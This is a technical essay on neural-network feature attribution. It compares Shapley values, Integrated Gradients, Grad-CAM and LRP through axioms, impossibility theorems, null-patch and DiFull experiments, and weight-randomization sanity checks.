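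However, the exact calculation requires all $2^d$ outputs for an arbitrary function, because each has a nonzero weight in the formula. With 20 inputs, that means about a million evaluations. For the 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image, the number of evaluations has more than 3,000 digits.

The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order takes about 10,000 evaluations for such an image, whereas Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 and LRP needs one backward pass. If the sampled orders are fixed in advance, the approximation still has all three properties, because each order has them by itself, but it no longer satisfies symmetry exactly. The exponential computation therefore comes from treating all orders alike, though even one order takes enough evaluations to be a good reason for using a method that breaks one of the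 three properties.

Sundararajan and colleagues also speculate that the mixed inputs could distort the scores, because these inputs can be as unlike the training data as the images in pixel-deletion tests.

Shapley values can also be computed for a hidden layer by treating its activations as the inputs to the upper part of the network and using their values at the baseline as the reference. Each layer's scores then add up to the same total. But this requires a separate calculation for every layer, with $2^m$ evaluations for a layer of $m$ neurons, and doesn't show how the scores at one layer arise from those above.

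### Paths from the baseline to the input

Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null-feature axiom, so the argument for Shapley values can't be the whole story. It belongs to a larger family, the path methods. Each of them moves from the baseline to the input along some curve $\gamma(t)$ and credits every input with the change in output that its own movement causes:

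$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt.$$

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Changing one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value follows the edges of the box that has those two points as opposite corners. Shapley values average the resulting attributions over all $d!$ orders in which the $d$ features can be changed.

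In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the null-feature axiom and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric path method. Later work found counterexamples and gaps in the proofs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) contains the corrected theorems.

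Symmetry turns out to be too weak, because it only restricts cases in which two inputs have equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a path whose coordinates move as

$$\gamma_i(t) = \bar{x}_i + (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, t^{(x_i - \bar{x}_i)^2}.$$

If two inputs have the same distance to travel, they move together, so symmetry holds. Otherwise, the input with the shorter distance is ahead at first. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 2), the second input stays larger until shortly before the end. For the maximum of the two inputs, a hand calculation gives scores of about (1.55, 1.45), while Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0).

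Their corrected account of path methods adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if moving the inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which each input moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction. Both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are in this class. The theorem covers analytic functions (smooth functions that equal their Taylor series near every point), and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend it to ReLU networks wherever the scores exist and the paths don't run along kinks.

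### Four ways to single out Integrated Gradients

To get from this class to one method takes stronger axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four combinations.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
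| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, null feature, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for analytic functions only | a fixed division of products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that the scores don't depend on the choice of units. If one input is a temperature, converting it from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusting the network to match must not change the scores. The path with the odd exponents fails this test because new units change the distances, which changes the shape of the path.

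The proof for monotone path methods is short. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ gets ahead of $x_2$ on some stretch of the path. Let both equal $a$ at the start of the stretch and $b$ at its end. Now choose a function that equals $x_1 x_2$ as long as this product lies between $a^2$ and $b^2$, and is constant otherwise. Swapping the inputs doesn't change this function, so symmetry demands equal scores. But the function changes only on that stretch, where $x_1$ is larger, so

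$$\int x_2\, dx_1 < \int x_1\, dx_1 = \frac{b^2 - a^2}{2} = \int x_2\, dx_2 < \int x_1\, dx_2.$$

The left end is the score of $x_1$ and the right end is the score of $x_2$. These scores differ, which contradicts symmetry, so all inputs must stay equal to each other along the path from all zeros to all ones. That path is therefore the diagonal. By affine scale invariance, the path between any other baseline and input is also a straight line.

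This argument takes for granted that the method follows a single path, which excludes Shapley values from the start. Symmetric monotonicity doesn't need that assumption. It compares scores per unit of change, $R_i/(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, even between different inputs of different functions. If the derivative of $f$ with respect to one input is nowhere larger than the derivative of $g$ with respect to another, the per-unit score can't be larger either. (An input that equals its baseline value gets zero.)

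Equal derivatives therefore imply equal per-unit scores, which determines the scores for the product $x_1 x_2$ with a zero baseline. The product's derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. The function $x_2^2/2$ has the same derivative with respect to $x_2$. It depends only on $x_2$, so completeness and the null-feature axiom give $x_2$ the full $x_2^2/2$, or $x_2/2$ per unit. In the product, $x_1$ must then also get $x_2/2$ per unit, for a score of $x_1 x_2/2$. By completeness, $x_2$ gets the other half.

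Repeating this step determines the attributions for all products of powers. Each input's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the attribution for $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_2$ gets one third. Linearity extends the result to polynomials, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend it to other analytic functions by approximating their derivatives with polynomials. Non-decreasing positivity then extends it to ReLU networks, again by approximation.

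All four theorems apply only where Integrated Gradients is defined. It is undefined for the maximum of two inputs at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, because the straight path runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives don't exist. Its scores also jump when the input crosses the kink. Shapley values are defined at (1, 1) and give each input one half.

### Two unique methods that disagree

For the maximum function at the input (3, 2), the unique method in one theorem gives scores of (2, 1), while the unique method in the others gives (3, 0). The theorems do not contradict each other, because they cover different sets of methods and the same words refer to different axioms in each.

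Shapley's symmetry axiom compares inputs only at the corners, where each input takes either its baseline or its actual value, while the symmetry axiom for Integrated Gradients compares them over the whole function. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 at the other three corners. The inputs are interchangeable at the corners, so Shapley's axiom requires one half for each. But swapping them in the formula gives $x_2^2 x_1$, a different function, so the Integrated Gradients axiom does not apply, and the method gives two thirds to $x_1$.

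Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme example, $x_1^{100} x_2$, in which Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. They call Shapley's equal division naive, given the structure of the function. Their criticism seems fair if one cares about gradual changes, because near (1, 1) a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output about a hundred times as much as the same increase in $x_2$. But equal division is right for someone who wants to know what happens when an input is missing, since removing either one reduces the output to zero.

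The function $f = x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$ at (1, 1) is a case that favours Shapley values. The output is zero at all four corners of the box, so switching inputs on or off never changes it, and both Shapley values are zero. Integrated Gradients follows a path through the interior of the box, where the function is positive, and gives −1/6 to $x_1$ and 1/6 to $x_2$.

Proportionality, an idea from economics, separates Integrated Gradients from Shapley values. The axiom says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, then each score, with a zero baseline, must be proportional to its input. Suppose two people invest 2 million and 1 million in a project that returns whatever exceeds 2 million, so that, in millions, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) = 1$. Under Integrated Gradients, they receive two thirds and one third of the return. Under Shapley values, they receive half each, because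 neither investment yields anything without the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, where the inputs are rarely interchangeable, as money is.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also share a limitation because both are complete and linear. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, any method with these two properties can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

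Completeness has its usual meaning here. Linearity is a narrower requirement about additive models, which are sums of functions of one input each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each input must get the score that the method would give to its own term. Combined with completeness, this fixes the scores of every additive model:

$$R_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(\bar{x}_j).$$

So the score depends on only two values of $f_j$, and what the function does everywhere else is free. Two functions of a single input show the consequence:

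$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are both 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$, $f$ has slope 1, while $g$ has passed its peak and has slope −1.

Suppose someone sees the score of 1 and has to say whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. For any rule they follow, let $p$ be the probability that it answers yes. The rule is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss that ignores the score.

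The argument requires a class of models rich enough to contain functions that behave differently near the input but agree on the score, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. It also requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, because otherwise completeness would restrict the behaviour there.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's local behaviour, to recourse, and to finding spurious features, which are inputs the model should not be using. The function with one peak from the discussion of depth, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$, shows the difficulty with spurious features. It is zero at 0 and at 1, so at $x = 1$ with a zero baseline its input scores zero, the same as an input the network ignores. The null-feature axiom guarantees that an ignored input scores zero, but an input that scores zero may still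 affect the output. The theorem does not assume that the scores are continuous, so allowing them to jump would not help.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

Bilodeau and colleagues name several limits of their result. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. For very local questions, the plain gradient works, and it is not a complete method. In the example, the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

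They also recommend querying the model directly. Repeated evaluations of the model can answer a concrete question better than many elaborate attribution methods. Raising the input to 1.01 changes $f$ to 1.01 and $g$ to 0.99, so one extra evaluation is enough to tell them apart. This approach requires a lot of computation when the question involves many inputs at once.

I think Integrated Gradients scores were never meant to answer these questions. In both functions, a score of 1 correctly measures how much the output rose when the input moved from 0 to 1. This makes the theorem a warning about how people read heatmaps rather than a defect in the calculation. The warning matters because recourse and the search for spurious features are among the main reasons people compute attributions. As a worst-case result, the theorem shows only that misleading models exist in the class, and experiments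 are needed to find out how often training produces one.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy both of the theorem's axioms, but the theorem limits the conclusions one can draw from their scores. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once.

A newer result does have the form that Sarpong and Commey describe, though it is about rankings of features across retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that if features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. ("Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, not that attributions add up to a required sum.) The core of the argument is a four-line contradiction. When two features are nearly interchangeable, one training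 run may produce a model that relies on the first and another an equally good model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking of all the features has to reverse between these models, so it cannot be stable. A proof assistant has checked the argument. The less certain part is how much the result matters, which depends on whether one wants to explain a particular model, for which a reversal is correct, or the data.

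### Choosing a method by choosing axioms

Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to retain. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct when the two disagree about a prediction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach a similar view despite their uniqueness theorems. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and note that in the theory of cost sharing, no one method can have all the desirable properties. They suggest using the less common axioms, such as proportionality, to identify the settings in which Integrated Gradients is the better choice.

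This works only if one can say what an axiom is for. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, give up the null-feature axiom because they want to find the genes that drive a biological process. A network may predict from the activity of a target gene alone, while a second gene, which the network ignores, controls the target. Ordinary attribution methods give the controlling gene no credit. Michiels and colleagues use a known causal graph to describe how the target's activity changes along the path, and credit the controlling gene with the part of the change that it causes.

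Suppose the network outputs the target's activity $x_2$, and each unit of the controlling gene's activity $x_1$ raises $x_2$ by half a unit. The input $(x_1, x_2)$ is (2, 3) and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 3). The causal version attributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 of the target's rise to $x_1$ and gives (1, 2). Both pairs add up to the output of 3.

As a description of the network, (1, 2) is wrong, because changing $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed does not change the output. It describes the biology better, provided the causal graph is right. On synthetic data with known causal effects, the causal version ranked features about as accurately as a Shapley method that uses the same kind of graph, and took minutes instead of hours.

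## Experiments on unused and redundant inputs

Integrated Gradients provably gives a score of zero to any input that the function ignores. Grad-CAM and many other methods have no such proof, and a proof covers only the formula, not the program that approximates it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) ran tests with known answers and found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. Testing the null-feature axiom this way requires an input that the network is certain to ignore. In a trained network, such inputs aren't known in advance, so experimenters have to create them by designing either the image or the network.

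### Patches made to order

In *Do Explanations Explain* (2022), Ashkan Khakzar and colleagues design the image. They start with random noise and a network trained on ImageNet, keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust the pixels of a small patch until the network responds to it in a chosen way. A second, untrained network produces the pixels, which helps the search avoid trivial solutions and gives the patch some of the texture of natural photographs. They also move the patch around during the search so that its effect doesn't depend on its location.

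The null-feature test uses two patches. The working patch $P$ raises the output for some class $a$. The null patch $N$ raises the output for another class $b$ but must leave the output for $a$ alone. To find $N$, the search minimises

$$\ell_b(N) + \bigl(f_a(P,N) - f_a(P)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f_a(N) - f_a(\varnothing)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f_a$ is the output for class $a$ when the noise image contains the listed patches, and $\ell_b(N)$ is small when $N$ strongly activates class $b$. The two squares penalise any effect on class $a$, with and without $P$ in the image. Both are necessary, because a patch can make no difference next to $P$ and still matter by itself. The network clearly recognises $N$, but as evidence for something else, so an explanation of class $a$ should give it nothing.

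Two more set-ups test class sensitivity, which requires the explanations for two classes to differ if the classes depend on different features. In the first, the image contains one patch for each class, and the researchers measure how much the two explanations overlap. In the second, the image contains only one patch, which raises the output for class $a$ and doesn't change the output for class $b$. They use a correlation across images to check whether the patch stands out equally in both explanations. The last set-up tests redundancy with two patches for the same class, either of which produces the same output alone as both do together. Here the researchers measure the correlation between the two patches' scores.

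The experiments cover nine methods, three of which are new to this report. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values with a backward pass similar to DeepLIFT's. IBA replaces hidden activations with noise and keeps the smallest region that preserves the predictive information. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region of the image that preserves the output. In the table, lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

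| Method | Null patch | Two classes, one patch | Two classes, two patches | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
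| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

The paper defines the first column as the null patch's share of the total attribution, but FullGrad's value of 1.00 would then leave nothing for the working patch. The figures make more sense as the null patch's score divided by the working patch's, which would mean that FullGrad and DeepSHAP give the two patches equal importance. Only Extremal Perturbation, Grad-CAM and IBA give the null patch little attribution. When the image contains a single patch, Extremal Perturbation also fails, and only Grad-CAM clearly succeeds. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removal may select the only predictive feature available, even when it predicts another class.

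### How a method with a proof can fail

Integrated Gradients did badly on the null patch, although it provably satisfies the null-feature axiom. These results are consistent because the patch is null in a weaker sense than the axiom requires. In the earlier example of $x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$ at (1, 1), switching $x_1$ on or off never changes the output, but Integrated Gradients still gives it −1/6. The search for $N$ likewise compares only images with the whole patch and images without it, while Integrated Gradients also includes the patch's effect at partial strength, where it may well affect class $a$. The choice of baseline can also matter, since a patch that has the same effect on the network as noise may not have the same effect as a black image.

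The patches are also only approximately null. The search stops once the unwanted effects fall below a threshold, and removing a patch that should not matter still changed the output by about 7% on average. A method may therefore be right to give the null patch a few percent of the working patch's score. The test can identify methods that assign importance to everything in the image, as FullGrad seems to, but it can't show that Extremal Perturbation's 0.047 is better than a slightly higher score.

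### Two copies of the same evidence

Redundant inputs are hard to score even when the function is fully known. The max network outputs 2 at (2, 2). Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 2, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each input a score of 0, as if the network used neither.

Scores of (0, 0) satisfy symmetry, which requires only that the two inputs get equal scores. They violate completeness, because with a zero baseline the scores must add up to 2. Together, the two axioms require (1, 1), which is also what Shapley values give. The null-feature axiom doesn't apply to either input, because each one raises the output from 0 to 2 when it alone is added to the baseline. A test that removes one input at a time doesn't cover that case, so it can't tell a redundant input from an unused one.

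Searching for the smallest sufficient region causes a different error. Either input is enough, so the search can return (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on an arbitrary choice. Extremal Perturbation's correlation of −0.680 fits this pattern, because one patch's score tends to be high when the other's is low. But Grad-CAM++ doesn't search for a smallest region and scored −0.571, so a low correlation must have other causes too. A high correlation doesn't prove symmetry either, since a method that always gave the first patch twice the score of the second would have a perfect correlation.

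Guided backpropagation has the best result in the last column, 0.703, but this is weak evidence that it handles redundant inputs well. It also scored the null patch highly and barely distinguished between classes, so it probably scores both redundant patches because it scores every patch. Khakzar and colleagues make this point and advise reading the redundancy results together with the others.

### Cutting the wires

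An experimenter can also ensure that the network ignores part of an image by disconnecting that part. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) starts from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game, which puts four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and asks for an explanation of one class. The localization score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. A perfect method gets 1, and a uniform heatmap gets 0.25.

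A low score on this test is ambiguous, because the network sees the whole grid. In one example, two photographs show different breeds of dog, and features of the second dog influence the output for the first. A method that highlights both dogs may be describing the network correctly.

Their stricter version, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own copy of the classification layers. The output for the top left photograph then has no connection to the other three, so any score outside the top left is an error. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, even when the network did not use it.

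Grad-CAM can assign importance to an input that the output doesn't depend on. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has an activation of 4 in the top left and bottom right cells, which cover different photographs, and 0 in the other two. The output depends only on the top left cell, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells and multiplies the whole map by the resulting weight of 1/4, so both photographs get a score of 1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient correctly gives 4 and 0. XGrad-CAM, the version with better conservation, uses a weight of 1/2 and gives each photograph 2. The total of 4 is correct, but half of it goes to a photograph that the output can't depend on.

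### The same layer for every method

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers of a network, while Integrated Gradients usually explains all of them. Rao and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, since explaining a shallow network is much easier. They therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer, treating everything below the chosen layer as preprocessing and explaining the rest. They computed 2,000 explanations per method for each test on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, added five larger networks and LRP.

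Both studies show the localization scores only in plots, so the table describes the results in words. RISE covers the image with 1,000 random masks and gives higher scores to pixels that were visible when the output was high.

| Method | Grid, input layer | Grid, final layer | DiFull, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | little better than 0.25 | good | near perfect |
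| Grad-CAM | median below 0.25 | good | worse than on the grid |
| Occlusion | mixed | good | good |
| RISE | poor | poor | poor |
| LRP, mainly the z+ rule | good | good | near perfect |

When each method was applied at the layer where it is usually used, Grad-CAM did much better than Integrated Gradients on the grid. The two did about equally well at the final layer, and Grad-CAM did worse at the input layer, so most of its apparent advantage comes from the choice of layer. Across all seven networks, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input improved steadily towards the final layer, whereas Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near the end.

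Some of the remaining difference comes from the resolution of the heatmaps. When Rao and colleagues blurred the input-layer heatmaps of Integrated Gradients on VGG-11, the heatmaps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the final layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so they now tended to succeed and fail on the same images. Blurring did not help Gradient × Input on networks with batch normalization, perhaps because normalization scrambles the signs of the contributions.

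LRP did best overall, but only with suitable rules. With γ at 0.01 or below in the convolutional layers, it localized poorly, particularly at the input. According to the extended study, higher values work better because they suppress negative contributions, so the signs found at the final layer are preserved down to the input. A good result at the input then largely repeats the result at the final layer, and the heatmap omits the effects of negative contributions in the layers between. LRP's near-perfect score on DiFull also depends on the implementation, since the rewrite with two cancelling neurons moves almost all the relevance to the disconnected photographs.

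Khakzar and colleagues made a smaller comparison across layers, applying two methods at four depths of a ResNet.

| Null-patch score | Layer 1 (nearest the input) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| IBA | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |

They conclude that these methods comply with the axioms only at the last layer. This overstates how well Grad-CAM++ did, since 0.453 is hardly compliance, and it doesn't quite fit IBA, which did slightly better at layer 3. On the class-sensitivity test with one patch, IBA's worst result was at layer 4.

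### Opposite verdicts

The two groups' results favor different methods. Grad-CAM was among the best at ignoring generated null patches, and Integrated Gradients was mediocre. On DiFull, Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect and Grad-CAM failed.

The unused input differs between the two tests. A generated null patch belongs to a different class from the one being explained, and Grad-CAM handles it well because it weights each feature map by its relevance to the explained class. In DiFull, the unused photograph most likely to be wrongly credited belongs to the same class, and Grad-CAM's averaged weights can't distinguish one location from another. Integrated Gradients is affected by how the input comes to be unused. In DiFull, the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero at every point of the path, so the score has to be zero. With a generated patch, the model's outputs match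 only at the endpoints of the path, so the score can be nonzero.

DiFull is therefore the cleaner test of the axiom, but any gradient-based method can pass it easily. It also does not measure how a method divides the score within the connected photograph. A heatmap that covered the top left photograph in uniform grey would get a perfect 1, so Rao and colleagues call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

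### Images unlike the training data

One objection to these experiments is that patches on noise and grids of four photographs don't resemble the images in ImageNet. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify each feature's contribution for any input, whether or not it resembles the training data. The same objection does count against pixel deletion, which uses damaged images to learn about the original photograph, whereas here the unusual image is itself being explained.

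The null-feature axiom covers every input, so one clear violation shows that a method fails it, however odd the image. The experiment can't establish how often violations occur on photographs. The search for null patches may even exaggerate the problem, because it only has to make the output the same with and without the patch. It doesn't discourage steep gradients in between, which would count against gradient methods. Passing the test is even weaker evidence, because a method that does well on noise may still fail on photographs.

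DiFull is less exposed to the objection than it appears, because each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone and its activations are those the network would compute for it anyway. Rao and colleagues do concede that typical networks aren't wired this way. They got similar results with DiPart, a milder version in which the network processes the whole grid and some information can leak across the borders between photographs. Of the three tests, the original grid test is the most vulnerable to the objection, since the network may respond to the other photographs in ways that it never would outside a grid.

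### Later tests, and transformers

All these results come from convolutional image networks and date from before 2025. Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work.

For their basic tests, Lee and colleagues build small networks by hand instead of training them, so the correct scores follow from the construction. One network computes a Boolean OR, which turns the redundancy problem into a standard test. In another, some inputs add the same amount to every logit. If the logits are $2 + c$ and $1 + c$, the first class has a probability of 0.73 whatever $c$ is, so $c$ is a null feature for the probability but not for the logit, which rises with $c$. A method that explains the logit, as most do, should therefore give $c$ a nonzero score, but this test would count that as an error. The toolkit also supports vision transformers and language models, though its hand-built networks are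 simple and only handle tables of numbers.

Other researchers use synthetic images of objects whose parts can be removed cleanly, which avoids much of the objection about strange inputs. The best-known example is FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. Its evaluation included convolutional networks and an early type of vision transformer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in nine widely used methods. However, these benchmarks define the correct score of a part by leave-one-out, the change in output when only that part is removed. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, the correct score of both is zero, and a method that divides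 the credit equally counts as wrong.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison on transformers. It tests 13 methods on eight networks, from convolutional ones to transformers with linear attention. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to the other networks. When the target was a bounding box, Grad-CAM and its relatives located objects best on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly with linear attention. Pixel-level masks showed that much of their lead came from the bounding-box test being too easy to separate the methods. The benchmark uses real photographs and builds in no unused inputs, so it can't be used to tell whether a badly placed score is the method's error or the network's.

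DiFull's guarantee would be easy to reproduce in a transformer. If attention from tokens outside a chosen group to tokens inside it is set to zero in every layer, and the output is computed only from the tokens outside, the group cannot affect the output. Gradient × Input would then pass automatically. Grad-CAM could again give scores to tokens that have no effect on the output, because its transformer version still averages gradients over positions.

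## Randomizing the network layer by layer

A heatmap should depend on what the network has learned, which training stores in the weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the heatmap unchanged, the heatmap can't have been explaining anything the network had learned.

An equal split among all inputs fails this requirement, because randomizing the weights can change only the shade of its uniform grey heatmap. The plain gradient does much better. For $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, it equals $(w_1, w_2)$, so every change to the weights changes the explanation.

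### From the last layer down

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the requirement experimentally. They gave the top layer of a trained network new random weights and recomputed the heatmap. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept all the others as trained, which shows how much an explanation depends on that layer. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages, and several small classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

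They compared each new heatmap with the original in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels' scores, and they computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Method | Effect of randomizing from the top down |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | heatmap changes |
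| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | signs change almost at once, but the outline of the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | no change at any stage |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* reports that a bug in the code kept these heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomized, so the last row is too negative. With the bug fixed, guided backpropagation still gave the same heatmap after the last layer was randomized, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts.

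The mixed result in the middle row comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 5) and the trained network's gradient is (3, −2, −1, 1). Gradient × Input gives (0, 0, −1, 5). If a randomized network has the gradient (−1, 4, 2, −2), the scores become (0, 0, 2, −10). The signs flip, but the absolute scores keep the same order, and the two black pixels score zero with any network. On images with a black background, the digit therefore stays visible whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), by Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues, also reports that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer of an Inception network was randomized.

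Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at heatmaps is a poor way to judge them. They ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, even though such a network has learned nothing general about digits.

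### The same heatmap for a cat and a dog

In *When Explanations Lie*, Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf extended the experiment to methods that replace the gradient in the backward pass with their own rule. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 images. Nearly all the methods failed, including LRP-α2β1, guided backpropagation, deconvolutional networks, the z+ rule (which deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use), and PatternAttribution, which learns from data which part of a neuron's input is signal and which is noise. DeepLIFT passed, and so did LRP-0, as expected, because it equals Gradient × Input.

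One of their examples requires no randomization. They applied the z+ rule to VGG-16 and explained the logits for Persian cat and King Charles spaniel on the same photograph. The two heatmaps were almost identical. After rescaling both to the range from 0 to 1, they report a difference of 0.000371 in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences. The heatmaps therefore don't show which pixels looked like a cat and which looked like a dog. More generally, when the team compared explanations of the correct class with explanations of a random one, the failing methods had an SSIM very close to 1, while the others were between 0.4 and 0.8.

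The z+ rule still conserves relevance at every neuron. Apart from the relevance that positive biases absorb, the scores in the first heatmap add up to the logit for the cat, and those in the second add up to the logit for the spaniel. These totals are correct, but they are nearly the only difference between the two explanations, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling each heatmap before displaying it.

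### Why the upper layers lose their influence

The cause is that the z+ rule's shares are never negative. Take two layers with two neurons each, and suppose that the upper neurons have relevance $r$ and $1 - r$. They pass the fractions $p$ and $q$, respectively, to the first lower neuron, and the rest to the second. The first lower neuron receives

$$p\,r + q\,(1 - r) = q + (p - q)\,r.$$

If $r$ changes, the lower score changes by $p - q$ times as much. Since $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, this factor can't exceed 1 in size, and it reaches 1 only if one upper neuron sends everything to the first lower neuron and the other sends everything to the second. Otherwise, two explanations that differ at the top become more alike with each step down.

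We can write the fractions as a matrix in which each column lists the shares that one upper neuron passes down. Here are three such steps, with $Z_1$ nearest the input:

$$Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the explanation for one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for another class starts with all its relevance on the second. The last column gives the cosine between the two lists of scores, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are proportional.

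| After step | First class | Second class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| $Z_3$ | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.61 |
| $Z_2$ | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.96 |
| $Z_1$ | 0.604, 0.396 | 0.544, 0.456 | 0.99 |

The first neuron's scores started 1 apart and ended 0.06 apart, which is the product of the three factors (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). Passing through the same three layers again would reduce the difference to 0.0036. The scores always add up to 1, so they would pass a conservation test at every step.

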